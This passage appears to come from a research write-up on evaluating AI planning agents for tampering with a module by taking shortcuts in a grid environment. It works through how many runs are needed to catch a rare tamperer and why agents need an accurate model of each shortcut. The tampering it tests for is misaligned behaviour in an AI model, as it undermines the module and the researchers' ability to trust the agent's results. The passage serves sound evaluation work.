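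Twenty runs can miss a rare failure. If 5% of agents tamper, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will. A combination that looks safe would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one tampering agent. The planners also need an accurate model of the grid, including what each shortcut does to the module. Otherwise a planner might leave a shortcut alone out of ignorance, and the researchers could mistake this for a lack of motive.
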